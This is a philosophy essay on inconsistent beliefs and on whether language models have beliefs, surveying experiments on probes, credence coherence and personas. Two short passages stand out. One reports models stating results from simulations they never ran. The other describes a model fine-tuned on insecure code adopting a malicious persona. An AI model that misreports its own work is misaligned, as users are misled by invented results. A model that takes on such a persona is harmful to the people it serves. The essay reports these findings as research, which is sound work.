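| a | Circle on the left | Yes, if there is no circle on the right |
| b | No circle on the left | No |
| c | Circle on the right | No |
| d | No circle on the right | Yes, if there is a circle on the left |

The right answer is *a* and *d*, but only five of 128 university students gave it. Most of the others chose *a* and *c*, or *a* alone. Stich says that these people clearly understood the task and believed their answers, which they defended vigorously, so we have no trouble describing them.

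Choosing the wrong cards is a mistake in reasoning, though, and someone can reason badly without having inconsistent beliefs. Better evidence of inconsistency came when some participants who had chosen only *a* removed the masks from *a* and *d* and found a circle under each. Many agreed that *d* showed the rule to be false but still insisted that they had needed to see only *a*. These two claims are hard to reconcile, yet we can easily understand someone who makes both.

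Stich suggests that when we describe people in terms of beliefs, we assume only that they are similar to us in relevant ways. We can attribute an error to someone if we can imagine making it ourselves. This explains why we readily accept that people have inconsistent beliefs about whales, but suspect a bad translation when someone seems to assert an open contradiction. It also means that a logician and a beginner might disagree about whether a third person has a given belief, just because they can imagine making different mistakes. But the objection to Dennett's stricter view does not depend on Stich's alternative, and the later method of starting from perfect rationality and revising downward largely avoids that objection.

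### Lewis's best fit

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, illustrates the problem of interpretation with a man called Karl. We know all the facts about Karl as a physical system and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains Lewis's later account of how to interpret a whole language at once. We treat everything Karl accepts as one large theory. The correct interpretation of his words is the one that comes closest to making that theory true, provided that the words stand for reasonably natural properties. Without this condition, we could make almost any consistent theory true by choosing strange enough meanings.

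The fit has to be approximate, because otherwise nobody could have both true and false beliefs. Suppose Karl says that whales are mammals, that all mammals have hair and that whales have no hair. If "whale" means *whale*, only the third statement is false. If it means *shark*, only the first is false. Each interpretation makes two of the three statements true, so we need to look at what else Karl says. If he says that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk, "whale" means *whale*, and we can attribute three inconsistent beliefs to him.

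Stalnaker, however, says that the theory we interpret must be consistent and include everything that follows from it. If we added everything that follows classically from Karl's three statements, his theory would contain every sentence and its negation. Any interpretation would make exactly one sentence in each pair true, so none would fit better than another. To interpret an inconsistent person in Lewis's way, we have to consider only what he actually accepts, or interpret each of his fragments separately.

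### What a finite mind can check

Christopher Cherniak thinks philosophers who make perfect consistency a condition of having beliefs overlook how long checking for it would take. A truth table is the standard way to test whether statements built with "and", "or" and "not" are consistent. It has one row for each combination of truth and falsity, so *n* independent statements need 2ⁿ rows. Three statements need eight rows, and ten need 1,024.

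Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculates what would happen with 138. The table would have

2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows.

Cherniak imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. In 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, it would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ rows, too few to complete the table for 138 logically independent beliefs. We have many more beliefs than that. Cherniak roughly estimates that a human mind contains three million items, including memories and skills.

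We can check many sets of statements for consistency with quicker methods than truth tables, and we don't need a table to see that "p" and "not-p" conflict. But most of our beliefs also involve words like "all" and "some". Cherniak points out that Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell us, for every such sentence, whether it follows from given premises, however fast the computer running it.

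Cherniak (1983) therefore argues for *minimal* rather than ideal rationality, partly from the structure of human memory. A minimally rational person makes some of the inferences that her beliefs support and removes some of the inconsistencies among them, but not necessarily all. Someone who never did either would have no beliefs. This condition is more plausible than perfect consistency, and everyone in Sommer and Lombrozo's experiments could meet it. It is vague about how much is enough, but Davidson's argument gave us no reason to expect a precise answer.

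Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, suggests a condition that is easier to test: beliefs differ from other attitudes in what happens to them when the person *detects* that they are irrational. If beliefs had to be mostly rational, many ordinary beliefs would not count. But if we counted every sincere assertion as a belief, however irrational, we could not distinguish beliefs from other attitudes. For example, a barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, while accepting the opposite at home. She can notice the conflict and carry on untroubled, whereas many people who noticed a conflict in their answers about whales wanted to change one.

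### Neither believing nor not believing

Sometimes the question of whether someone believes something has no good yes-or-no answer. Suppose Jay sincerely says that flying is safer than driving, and can quote the figures. But he feels safe in a car and terrified on a plane, and he drives nine hours to avoid a short flight. He has some of the dispositions we expect of someone who believes that flying is safer, and lacks others. Eric Schwitzgebel calls this *in-between believing*. He thinks "believes" is a vague word, and that in cases like this neither "Jay believes it" nor "Jay does not believe it" is right.

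We can describe what Jay tends to say, feel and do, and add nothing more. Similarly, we could measure the gap between Ripley's circle and the square even though the circle was neither clearly near the square nor clearly not near it. Describing Jay this way differs from attributing two contradictory beliefs to him. It also differs from saying that he both believes and does not believe that flying is safer, which would be a contradictory description, like the one in the last row of our first table about Mara.

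In-between cases therefore make some apparent contradictions disappear. If Jay is in between believing that flying is safer and believing that it isn't, he does not fully have either belief. But his fear of flying may have nothing to do with what he believes, since people can fear what they know to be harmless. We could find out by asking whether he also pays more for travel insurance when he flies, or urges his children to take the car. The more his choices depend on treating flying as dangerous, the less plausible it is that he is merely afraid.

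We shouldn't use this approach for every conflict. Someone who gives inconsistent answers about whales without hesitation may have everything we expect of someone who believes each answer, except the tendency to put the answers together.

### The preface paradox

So far, inconsistency has looked like a failing that we should expect in finite minds. David Makinson described a case in 1965 in which it seems perfectly reasonable. In the version that Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, discusses, Anna has written a history book after years of study, and she believes every claim in it. But she knows that she can make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one false claim. (We should take her to mean the main text. If the preface counted too and everything else was true, her sentence would be true if and only if it was false.)

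Suppose that the main text makes 100 claims, that Anna has a credence of 0.99 in each, and that she treats them as independent. Then the probability that they are all true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

and the probability that at least one is false is about 0.63. If the book made 459 such claims, she could be more confident that it contained a mistake than she was of any single claim in it.

The claims in a real history book are not independent. If Anna took all of them from one archive, they might be either all true or all false, and the probability that they were all true would then still be 0.99. But this is an extreme case, and most books draw on many sources.

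Anna's 101 beliefs, including the one about the preface, cannot all be true, although her credences obey the laws of probability. This is multi-state inconsistency, and she can be fully aware of it. She becomes less confident as she joins her beliefs together, so she does not need Davidson's boundary to keep them apart. Her credence in a conjunction of ten claims is about 0.90, and for 69 claims it is just below one half. She can therefore safely combine a few of her beliefs, but she has no reason to believe the conjunction of all 100.

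Johnston's strongest argument against Davidson is that becoming consistent would not make us more rational. Anyone with enough beliefs on enough subjects has good reason to think that at least one of them is false. To be consistent, we would have to give up either this modest belief, which we have excellent evidence for, or a very large number of the others.

### Whether Anna is really inconsistent

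Lai argues that no rational beliefs are inconsistent in the preface paradox. The argument concerns the principle that everyone's whole system of beliefs should be consistent. This principle, according to Lai, assumes that each person has a *unified* system, in which all their beliefs are available to guide everything they do. Lai then reasons as follows:

1. Anna's belief system is either unified or not.
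2. If it is not unified, the principle does not apply to her, so we have no basis for calling her beliefs inconsistent.
3. If it is unified, she is not justified in believing that her book contains a mistake, so the inconsistency does not arise among her rational beliefs.
4. Either way, her rational beliefs are consistent.

The second step confuses being inconsistent with breaking a rule against inconsistency. An ambulance that is exempt from a speed limit can still go faster than the limit. Similarly, whether or not Anna *ought* to be consistent, her 101 beliefs cannot all be true. Dividing them into fragments may show that each fragment is consistent, but the 101 beliefs taken together are still inconsistent.

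To support the third step, Lai says that such a preface would be absurd in a two-sentence book if the writer remembered both sentences and the reasons for them. An ideal reasoner with a unified mind could remember a whole book just as clearly, so the preface would be absurd for her too.

But the difference comes from the number of claims, not from memory. If the claims are independent and each has a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability of at least one mistake is about 0.02 for two claims and about 0.63 for 100, even if Anna remembers every word. She could not discover through perfect memory and logic alone that a parish clerk had written down the wrong date in 1742.

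Lai replies that if we take into account evidence that Anna has never encountered, we will end up as sceptics. We would have to doubt that there was still furniture in a room we had just left, because a skilled thief might have taken it. But historians do get dates wrong, and we can allow for this without worrying about such unlikely possibilities. Anna doesn't have to give up any particular claim either, and can go on believing each one with 0.99 confidence.

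Lai's third step would be right if believing something meant being certain of it. If Anna had a credence of 1 in each of her 100 claims, she would have to give the preface a credence of 0. But if belief required certainty, almost nobody would believe anything in a history book, including the person who wrote it. As long as we can believe things we are not certain of, Anna's beliefs are both rational and inconsistent.

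### Measuring incoherence with bets

Credences can also conflict, and we can measure by how much. Suppose Mara has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. If she is willing to pay whatever she thinks a bet is worth, she will pay £0.60 for a bet that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and another £0.60 for a bet that pays £1 if it doesn't rain. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she will have spent £1.20 to get back £1, losing £0.20 whatever the weather.

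| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | What someone could get her to do | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Buy both bets for £1.00 and receive £1.00 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Buy both bets for £1.20 and receive £1.00 | £0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Buy both bets for £1.80 and receive £1.00 | £0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Sell both bets for £0.60 and pay out £1.00 | £0.40 |

For a statement and its negation, the certain loss on £1 bets is the amount by which the sum of the two credences differs from 1. We have to fix the size of the bets, because £10 bets would make every loss ten times larger without making Mara any less coherent. The distance measure in Cruz and colleagues' study of conspiracy theories ranks pairs of credences in the same order, giving about 0.14 for credences of 0.6 and 0.6 and about 0.57 for 0.9 and 0.9.

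The same method shows why a preface that would be absurd in a short book can be sensible in a long one. Suppose an author has a credence of 0.99 in each of her book's two claims, and 0.5 that at least one of them is false. She would pay £2.48 for three £1 bets, one on each claim and one on there being a mistake. If both claims are true, the bets on them pay. If one is false, the bet on the other claim and the bet on a mistake pay. If both are false, only the bet on a mistake pays. She gets back at most £2.00, so she is certain to lose at least £0.48. Anna would pay about £99.63 for £1 bets on her 100 claims and on the preface. If at most one claim is false, she gets back £100 and makes a profit. No set of bets that she thinks fair would guarantee her a loss, because her credences are coherent.

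Real people would not always lose this money. Mara might buy one bet and refuse the other once she saw them together, or she might not gamble at all. It is better to treat the bets as a way to show that her estimates conflict, and the loss as a measure of how much. She could easily arrive at credences of 0.6 and 0.6 through a slip in estimating two things separately. Credences of 0.9 and 0.9 are close to believing both that it will rain and that it won't, so we would want to check that she had understood the questions before attributing those credences to her.

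### Conflicting desires and circular preferences

Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so someone who has them is mistaken about something. A man who wants both to marry and to stay single need not have made any mistake, and most decisions involve giving up something we want.

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher after comparing them on price, size and anything else that matters. Davidson gives an example of a man whose preferences form a circle. The man wants to rent one of three houses: a large one for $1,000 a month, a medium one for $800 and a small one for $600. He prefers the large house to the medium one because the difference in rent is fairly small, and he prefers the medium house to the small one for the same reason. But he prefers the small house to the large one because a difference of $400 outweighs the extra space.

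Someone could exploit these preferences. Suppose the man has the small house and an agent offers him a series of exchanges, each for a $10 fee.

| Offer | Why he accepts | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|
| The medium house for the small one | The extra space is worth another $200 a month | $10 |
| The large house for the medium one | The extra space is worth another $200 a month | $20 |
| The small house for the large one | Saving $400 a month is worth the loss of space | $30 |

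He is back where he started, and $30 poorer. His preferences have the same structure as the picture of three tiles, each in front of the next. Any two of them fit a single ranking, but all three together would put the large house above itself. A man can make these three choices, even though nobody could arrange real tiles that way.

Davidson imagines the man replying that he prefers the small house to the large one only when the third is unavailable. If all three are available, he will take the large one. Davidson admits that it is hard to explain why this is irrational, and that many questionable assumptions are needed to show that the man would lose money. For example, the agent has to offer the houses in pairs, and the man has to consider each offer without thinking about the next. If he realises that all three houses will stay on the market, he can move to the large one, pay $20 in fees,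 and refuse the third exchange.

Davidson nevertheless thinks that the man is committed to ranking the houses consistently, because anyone who has preferences mostly ranks things consistently. This conclusion seems too strong, because the general argument for charity shows only that most of a person's preferences must fit together. A man could have one circular preference about houses and still choose sensibly among jobs, meals and holidays. Before we attribute even one circular preference to him, we should check that he was comparing the same options each time. He may have changed his mind between offers, or he may have learned from the third offer that small houses were available again. If neither happened, and he accepts the same three exchanges the next day, we can say that his preferences are circular and predict that he will accept the exchanges again.

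## Attributing beliefs and goals to language models that contradict themselves

A man who keeps exchanging houses can tell us whether he changed his mind, but the answers of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to interpret. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or part of a word, that might come next. The chatbot uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers first train a model to predict text that people have written, then adjust it to give answers that people prefer.

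Language models sometimes contradict themselves when we reword a question, and some people conclude that they have no beliefs. If Mara believes that Paris is in France, she will say so whether we ask if Paris is in France or if France contains Paris. A model that says yes to only one of these questions seems to be responding to the wording, without any belief about where Paris is. Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan argue more generally that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words.

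In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) answer that the general reason rests on confusing what a system is for with how it works. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, including keeping track of what was true. Similarly, a model might predict text better by keeping track of which sentences are true. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer could be no.

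This does not address the changing answers, but people's answers also depend on how we ask. The order of the questions affected how many people were inconsistent about whales, but we did not conclude that they had no beliefs on the subject. Such changes count against attributing a belief to a model only if there are so many that the belief would not help us explain or predict what the model does.

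### Four standards for a representation

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a model's behaviour is enough to reveal its beliefs. We can measure a person's confidence by offering a bet, but a model cannot collect winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, and nobody has comparable access to a brain. They can train a *probe*, a small separate program that takes the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence and estimates whether the model represents the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief.

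| Standard | What it requires | A way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Most of the beliefs we decode are true, on subjects the model should know about | The model answers questions about capital cities well, but the probe's readings are no better than guesses |
| Coherence | The beliefs are roughly consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to sentences with "and" and "not" | The reading for "Paris is in France" is high, and so is the reading for "Paris is not in France" |
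| Uniformity | One method of decoding works for every subject | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The representation helps to determine what the model does | Altering the representation makes no difference to the model's answers |

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone to attribute beliefs to a language model. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were good at telling true sentences from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Those models are now out of date, but it is still easy to mistake a probe that tracks something else for one that tracks truth, because the true sentences in any usable test will also share other properties, such as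 being easy to check online. A coherent set of sentences may also be false, since the sentences that are true in some other possible world are perfectly coherent.

Under the standard of use, information that a researcher can extract from a model counts as the model's belief only if the model uses it. *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) reports a gap between inferring a fact and using it. Across seven models, the larger ones were better at inferring a hidden fact from accumulating evidence, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the outcome that depended on the fact.

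A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, so a model that sometimes contradicts itself may still have something worth calling beliefs, as people do.

### Why picking likely words can produce conflicts

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that some incoherence comes from the way language models choose their words, so making the models larger will not remove it. Suppose Ann and Ben are in a race that only one person can win. In three separate conversations, we ask a model how likely it is that Ann will win, that Ben will win, and that one of the two will win. The model's three probabilities come from three separate sets of odds.

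| Set of odds | Weight | Ann wins | Ben wins | Ann or Ben wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent, because the last figure is the sum of the two before it. The weight is the probability that the model assigns to an answer from that row. If the chatbot always picks the most likely answer, it will say that Ann has a 30% chance of winning and Ben has a 40% chance, both from the first row. But the second and third rows both have 30% as the chance that one of them wins, so that answer has a combined weight of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for 70%. The chatbot will therefore say that there is a 30% chance that one of them wins, although its first two answers add up to 70%.

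Someone could turn these answers into a sure loss. The chatbot would pay $30 for a bet that pays $100 if Ann wins and $40 for a similar bet on Ben, and would sell a bet on "Ann or Ben" for $30. If either runner wins, the $100 it receives goes straight out again. If neither does, no bet pays. It loses $40 in every case. A person who was unsure which odds were right would avoid this by averaging them. For Ann, that gives

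0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%.

The averages for Ben and for "Ann or Ben" are 25% and 46%, so the person's answers are coherent.

Choices can be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to ranking three options in the order ABC, and 0.2 each to the orders BCA, CAB and CBA. Asked to choose between two at a time, it will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a weight of 0.6. These choices form a circle, as did those of the man with the three houses. A committee of five can vote in the same circle even if every member has a consistent ranking.

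Goldstein's general argument has four steps:

1. A language model's answers depend on how likely each answer is to follow the question.
2. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities would respect the meanings of the sentences, so that the weight on "yes" to one question would match the weight on "no" to its negation.
3. The model will spread its probabilities over several views, because the text it learned from contains many views.
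4. So its answers to some sets of related questions will conflict.

The third step has two weaknesses. If the first set of odds had a weight of 0.51, the most likely answer to every question would come from that set, and all the answers would be coherent. A weight of 0.51 is far from certainty, so this is compatible with Goldstein's claim that training discourages models from being certain of the next word. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, so it could work out that the average for Ann is 21% and put nearly all its probability on that figure.

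The argument is stronger for chatbots that pick their words partly at random, as most do. Even if one row had a weight of 0.9, all three answers would come from that row only about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), and eventually some of the answers would conflict. Such a chatbot will therefore not be perfectly coherent across separate conversations, though the argument does not establish how often it will be incoherent, or by how much.

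### Ideal rationality and belief

Nobody we have discussed is ideally rational, so Goldstein needs a further argument to show that models lack beliefs. Goldstein accepts that people with circular preferences can still have beliefs and desires, because we can explain most of what they do as pursuing what they want, with errors caused by noise or a few particular biases. Goldstein argues that a language model's lapses are due to neither noise nor bias, and that everything the model does is better explained as following its token probabilities, whatever the result.

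But the same behavior can have two good explanations. Someone who knew the state of every nerve cell in Jay's brain could explain why he stayed away from the party without mentioning Sally, and it would still be true that he stayed away because he believed she would be there. Dennett's method is useful because it lets us predict what a system will do without knowing its inner workings, whereas we have to run a model to find out its token probabilities. If attributing beliefs to a model lets us predict its answers to new questions, then an interpretationist, who thinks that having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way, has no reason to deny that the model has them.

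Goldstein leaves room for this reply by asking how widespread the failures are. One suggestion in the manuscript is to measure how often models are incoherent, and to count them as having beliefs if they are incoherent no more often than people.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models' beliefs predict what they do, in the most direct test of this so far, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, cases from three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the description of a social science experiment and judged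 which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 separate prompts about each of the 500 cases in each domain. The prompts about kidney disease were of the following kinds.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Give the probability of disease, from 0 to 1 |
| Choice from a scale | 2 | Choose between "very unlikely" and "very likely", or pick a range of percentages |
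| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient be screened? |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease; lose 1 if not |
| Costs of error | 4 | Missing the disease costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient |

The last three examples call for the same decision. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth taking when 4*p* is at least 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is at least 1/5, or 20%. The same sum gives the answer when a missed case costs four times as much as a needless screening. In general, a gain of *r* points against a loss of 1 makes the bet worth taking when

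*p* ≥ 1/(*r* + 1).

Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then supposed that behind a model's 16 answers about a case was a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, its degree of belief that the patient has the disease. The higher *z* is, the more likely the model should be to screen the patient or take the bet. They described each decision by a threshold *t*, at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and a steepness *b*, which measures how sharply its decisions change around that threshold:

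odds of saying yes = (odds of *z* / odds of *t*)^*b*,

where the odds of a probability *x* are *x*/(1 − *x*). To see what the steepness does, suppose that the threshold is 0.2.

| Hidden number *z* | Chance of yes if *b* = 1 | Chance of yes if *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 90% |

A model with the higher steepness acts almost as if it had a definite cut-off, while the decisions of a model with the lower steepness depend only loosely on *z*. Smolin and Wilder found that the percentages for weak models were more like those in the first column, and that the percentages for stronger models came closer to those in the second.

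They estimated thresholds and steepnesses from some of the cases. For each case they had held back, they then estimated *z* from only the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the answers about probability. These predictions could not have worked with a single number if the answers had nothing in common.

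The predictions worked well for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder measured success by *concordance*, which is how often their predictions correctly ordered a pair of cases in which the model's answers to a prompt differed. Guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.80 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions, so there was no sign that the models used one estimate when they stated probabilities and another when they made decisions.

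In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds and steepnesses from two domains and two of the three kinds of instruction (thresholds, bets and costs), then predicted decisions in the third domain under the third kind of instruction. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate. This is impressive evidence, because merely memorising how a model answers questions about kidney disease would not help predict how it will bet on werewolves.

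Weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the decision was presented as a bet. For example, a model might give a 40% chance of disease and then refuse a bet that is worth taking at any probability above 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these seemingly inconsistent answers may both depend on one degree of belief, which the model does not convert accurately into the numbers each prompt asks for. They also note that refusing the bet might reflect risk aversion. These effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they compared.

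The experiments tested only cases that depended on a yes-or-no question and called for a single decision, unlike most of what people use models for. Smolin and Wilder also left out any case in which they could not read all 16 of a model's answers, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for the older Llama 3.1 70B. Concordance measures only the order of the cases, so a model that was always too cautious could still get a high score.

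Other kinds of task have given similar results. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models made a series of biochemical choices, learning from each result, and their stated beliefs matched their choices well. It would also be useful to give Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts to people, to make the comparison between models and humans that Goldstein suggested.

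### Probabilities that do not add up

All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts about a case concern the same event. They never asked a model how likely it is that the patient does *not* have kidney disease. A model could therefore do very well in these experiments while giving a credence of 0.6 to disease and 0.6 to no disease, as Mara did with rain. Smolin and Wilder found that a model uses one estimate for several purposes, but they did not test whether its estimates of different events are consistent with each other.

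Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting a rating of 95% or higher. They then checked whether someone who bet according to those probabilities could be guaranteed to lose. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability rule produced violations in more than half of the 30 scenarios. When they asked about all the events in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma 4. These counts do not measure the size of the losses.

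Goldstein had expected this contrast. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. If it has already given 30% for Ann and 40% for Ben, it can add them to get 70%. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have nothing that keeps their answers consistent across conversations. This seems right, though the good results within a conversation may come partly from arithmetic done on the spot, just as some people may have worked out their answer about whales from their earlier answers.

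Filbry and colleagues studied how models change their probabilities when they get new evidence, which should follow Bayes's rule. Models did badly if they had to answer at once, but with written reasoning they got almost exactly the right results on a simple problem about invented proteins. On a harder version, the models' output correctly stated that a computer simulation was needed, then reported results from simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once it could run code.

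*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for models to take in evidence. Some led to nearly Bayesian changes, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on the task. This can happen when a model's starting assumptions are wrong, because perfect reasoning from them carries the mistake into the conclusion. So a departure from Bayes's rule shows that a model's probabilities are not all consistent with one another, but it is poor evidence that the model has no beliefs, since people also depart from the rule and sometimes do better for it.

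Perhaps a model's internal representations are coherent, and the conflicts arise only when it puts its estimates into words. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, examined this with probes on 12 models. A probe estimated how far a model represented a sentence as true, as false, or as neither, and did the same for sentences of the form "Given *x*, P". The estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but the adjustments needed to make them so were small, with a median between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because these numbers come from a probe that the researchers trained, some of the coherence or incoherence may belong to the probe.

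Dies and colleagues were mainly interested in how well a belief survives alongside others. A model might represent "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" as equally likely to be true, but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as possible. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable. They measured a belief's stability as the proportion of statements the model does not reject that, if assumed true, leave the belief in place. They then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs the models held with equal confidence, the less stable ones changed more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This is some evidence that the probes had found something the models use, as the fourth standard requires.

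Probabilities are therefore often incoherent across separate conversations, but usually only slightly so in the internal measurements. Neither finding conflicts with Smolin and Wilder's. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated beliefs fit its actions, and points out that someone can sincerely hold beliefs that do not obey the laws of probability.

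### The model, the conversation or the persona

If a chatbot tells one user that a player is probably a werewolf and tells another that the same player probably isn't, the answers conflict. But we can't say that anyone has inconsistent beliefs until we know whether both answers came from one believer, because two witnesses can contradict each other without either being inconsistent.

David Chalmers has distinguished several things that a user might be talking to. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) add two candidates to his list. Both involve *personas*, which are stable characters that a model can take on, such as the helpful assistant.

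| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The fixed set of numbers that training produces | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| A physical instance | A machine that is running the model | One conversation may move between machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A user can sometimes make it change character halfway through |
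| A thread | A whole conversation, even if one model replaces another | The new model has to build its own representations from the transcript |
| A persona, in one conversation or across many | A recognisable character with fairly steady beliefs and values | Many of the roles a model can play are too brief or too shallow to count |

Chalmers prefers the thread because he wants whatever we are talking with to last through the conversation. Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate he considers for a lasting mind. He thinks almost nothing except the written transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting speaker is therefore an illusion.

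Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over, because a model stores information as it processes each token and can use it when processing later ones. In an experiment with Anthropic's Claude, researchers asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude had begun the line, and then steered its choice of words towards that ending. If another model took over halfway through, it would get the words written so far but not this representation, and might end the line differently. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a conversation with two models involves two minds in succession, if it involves any. This is a good answer to Birch and a reasonable objection to the thread, at least if minds depend on representations.

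There is also evidence that language models have personas. When researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The training seems to have pushed the model towards a general "evil" character that was already available. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits such as evil, and they can strengthen or weaken a trait by altering the activity along its direction. In one recent study, a model's representation of whether a claim is true also depended on the persona. A single model could then represent a claim as true in one character and as false in another. That would resemble a person whose beliefs are fragmented, except that we might prefer to say that each character has its own beliefs.

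Smolin and Wilder's experiments bear on this choice. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason in writing about each case five separate times. They then made five copies of the conversation from the end of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in every copy. With 30 cases in each domain, each model gave 750 answers per domain. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

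Suppose, for example, that a model answers 50% and 70% after one piece of reasoning, and 30% and 50% after another. The averages for the two pieces are 60% and 40%. The variance of all four answers is 200, and the variance of the two averages is 100, so the reasoning accounts for half of the variation. The other half comes from differences between copies that started from the same reasoning.

Copies that had reasoned differently were still fairly good guides to each other. It therefore seems best to treat the model as having general tendencies to believe certain things, and a particular conversation as having a more definite belief once the reasoning in it has reached one. We should use the model's tendencies to predict what a chatbot will say to the next user, and the conversation's belief to predict what the chatbot will do with the estimate it has just given us.

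On this view, when two users get conflicting answers, each conversation may still be consistent. The conflict belongs at most to the model, which has tendencies to give both answers. To find a conflict like the one Sommer and Lombrozo found in people, we would have to get both answers in one conversation, show them to the chatbot together, and see whether it withdrew one. We would also have to check that it had not taken on a different character between the two answers.

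### Sceptics and defenders

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) and Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2024), among others, have defended the view that language models have minds or mental states. Goldstein also argues that models can never be ideally rational, so the two positions are evidently compatible. According to Beckmann and Butlin, defences of mental states in models start from how useful beliefs and desires are for explaining and predicting a model's behaviour. This starting point is much better supported than it was in 2024, because Smolin and Wilder's results show that the predictions succeed under new instructions and on new subjects.

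A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief, as Smolin and Wilder themselves say of their findings. Shanahan and others have compared a language model to a performer who can play many different characters. A good enough imitation of a consistent believer would give consistent answers about kidney disease, and an observer could predict those answers from a single number. Similarly, a theatregoer can predict what Hamlet will do from what Hamlet believes, without attributing those beliefs to the actor.

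The defender's best answer is that an actor has other beliefs, which show when he stops acting. If someone shouts that the theatre is on fire, the actor playing Hamlet drops the role and runs. We can tell acting from believing because the pretence guides only part of what the actor does. So a sceptic who calls a model's beliefs a performance should be able to say what else the model does that would show it is performing. This is easy for a character that a user has requested, since the user can ask the chatbot to stop, but much harder for the assistant that answers by default. Beckmann and Butlin report the theory that training makes the assistant a privileged character, to which the model returns without being asked.

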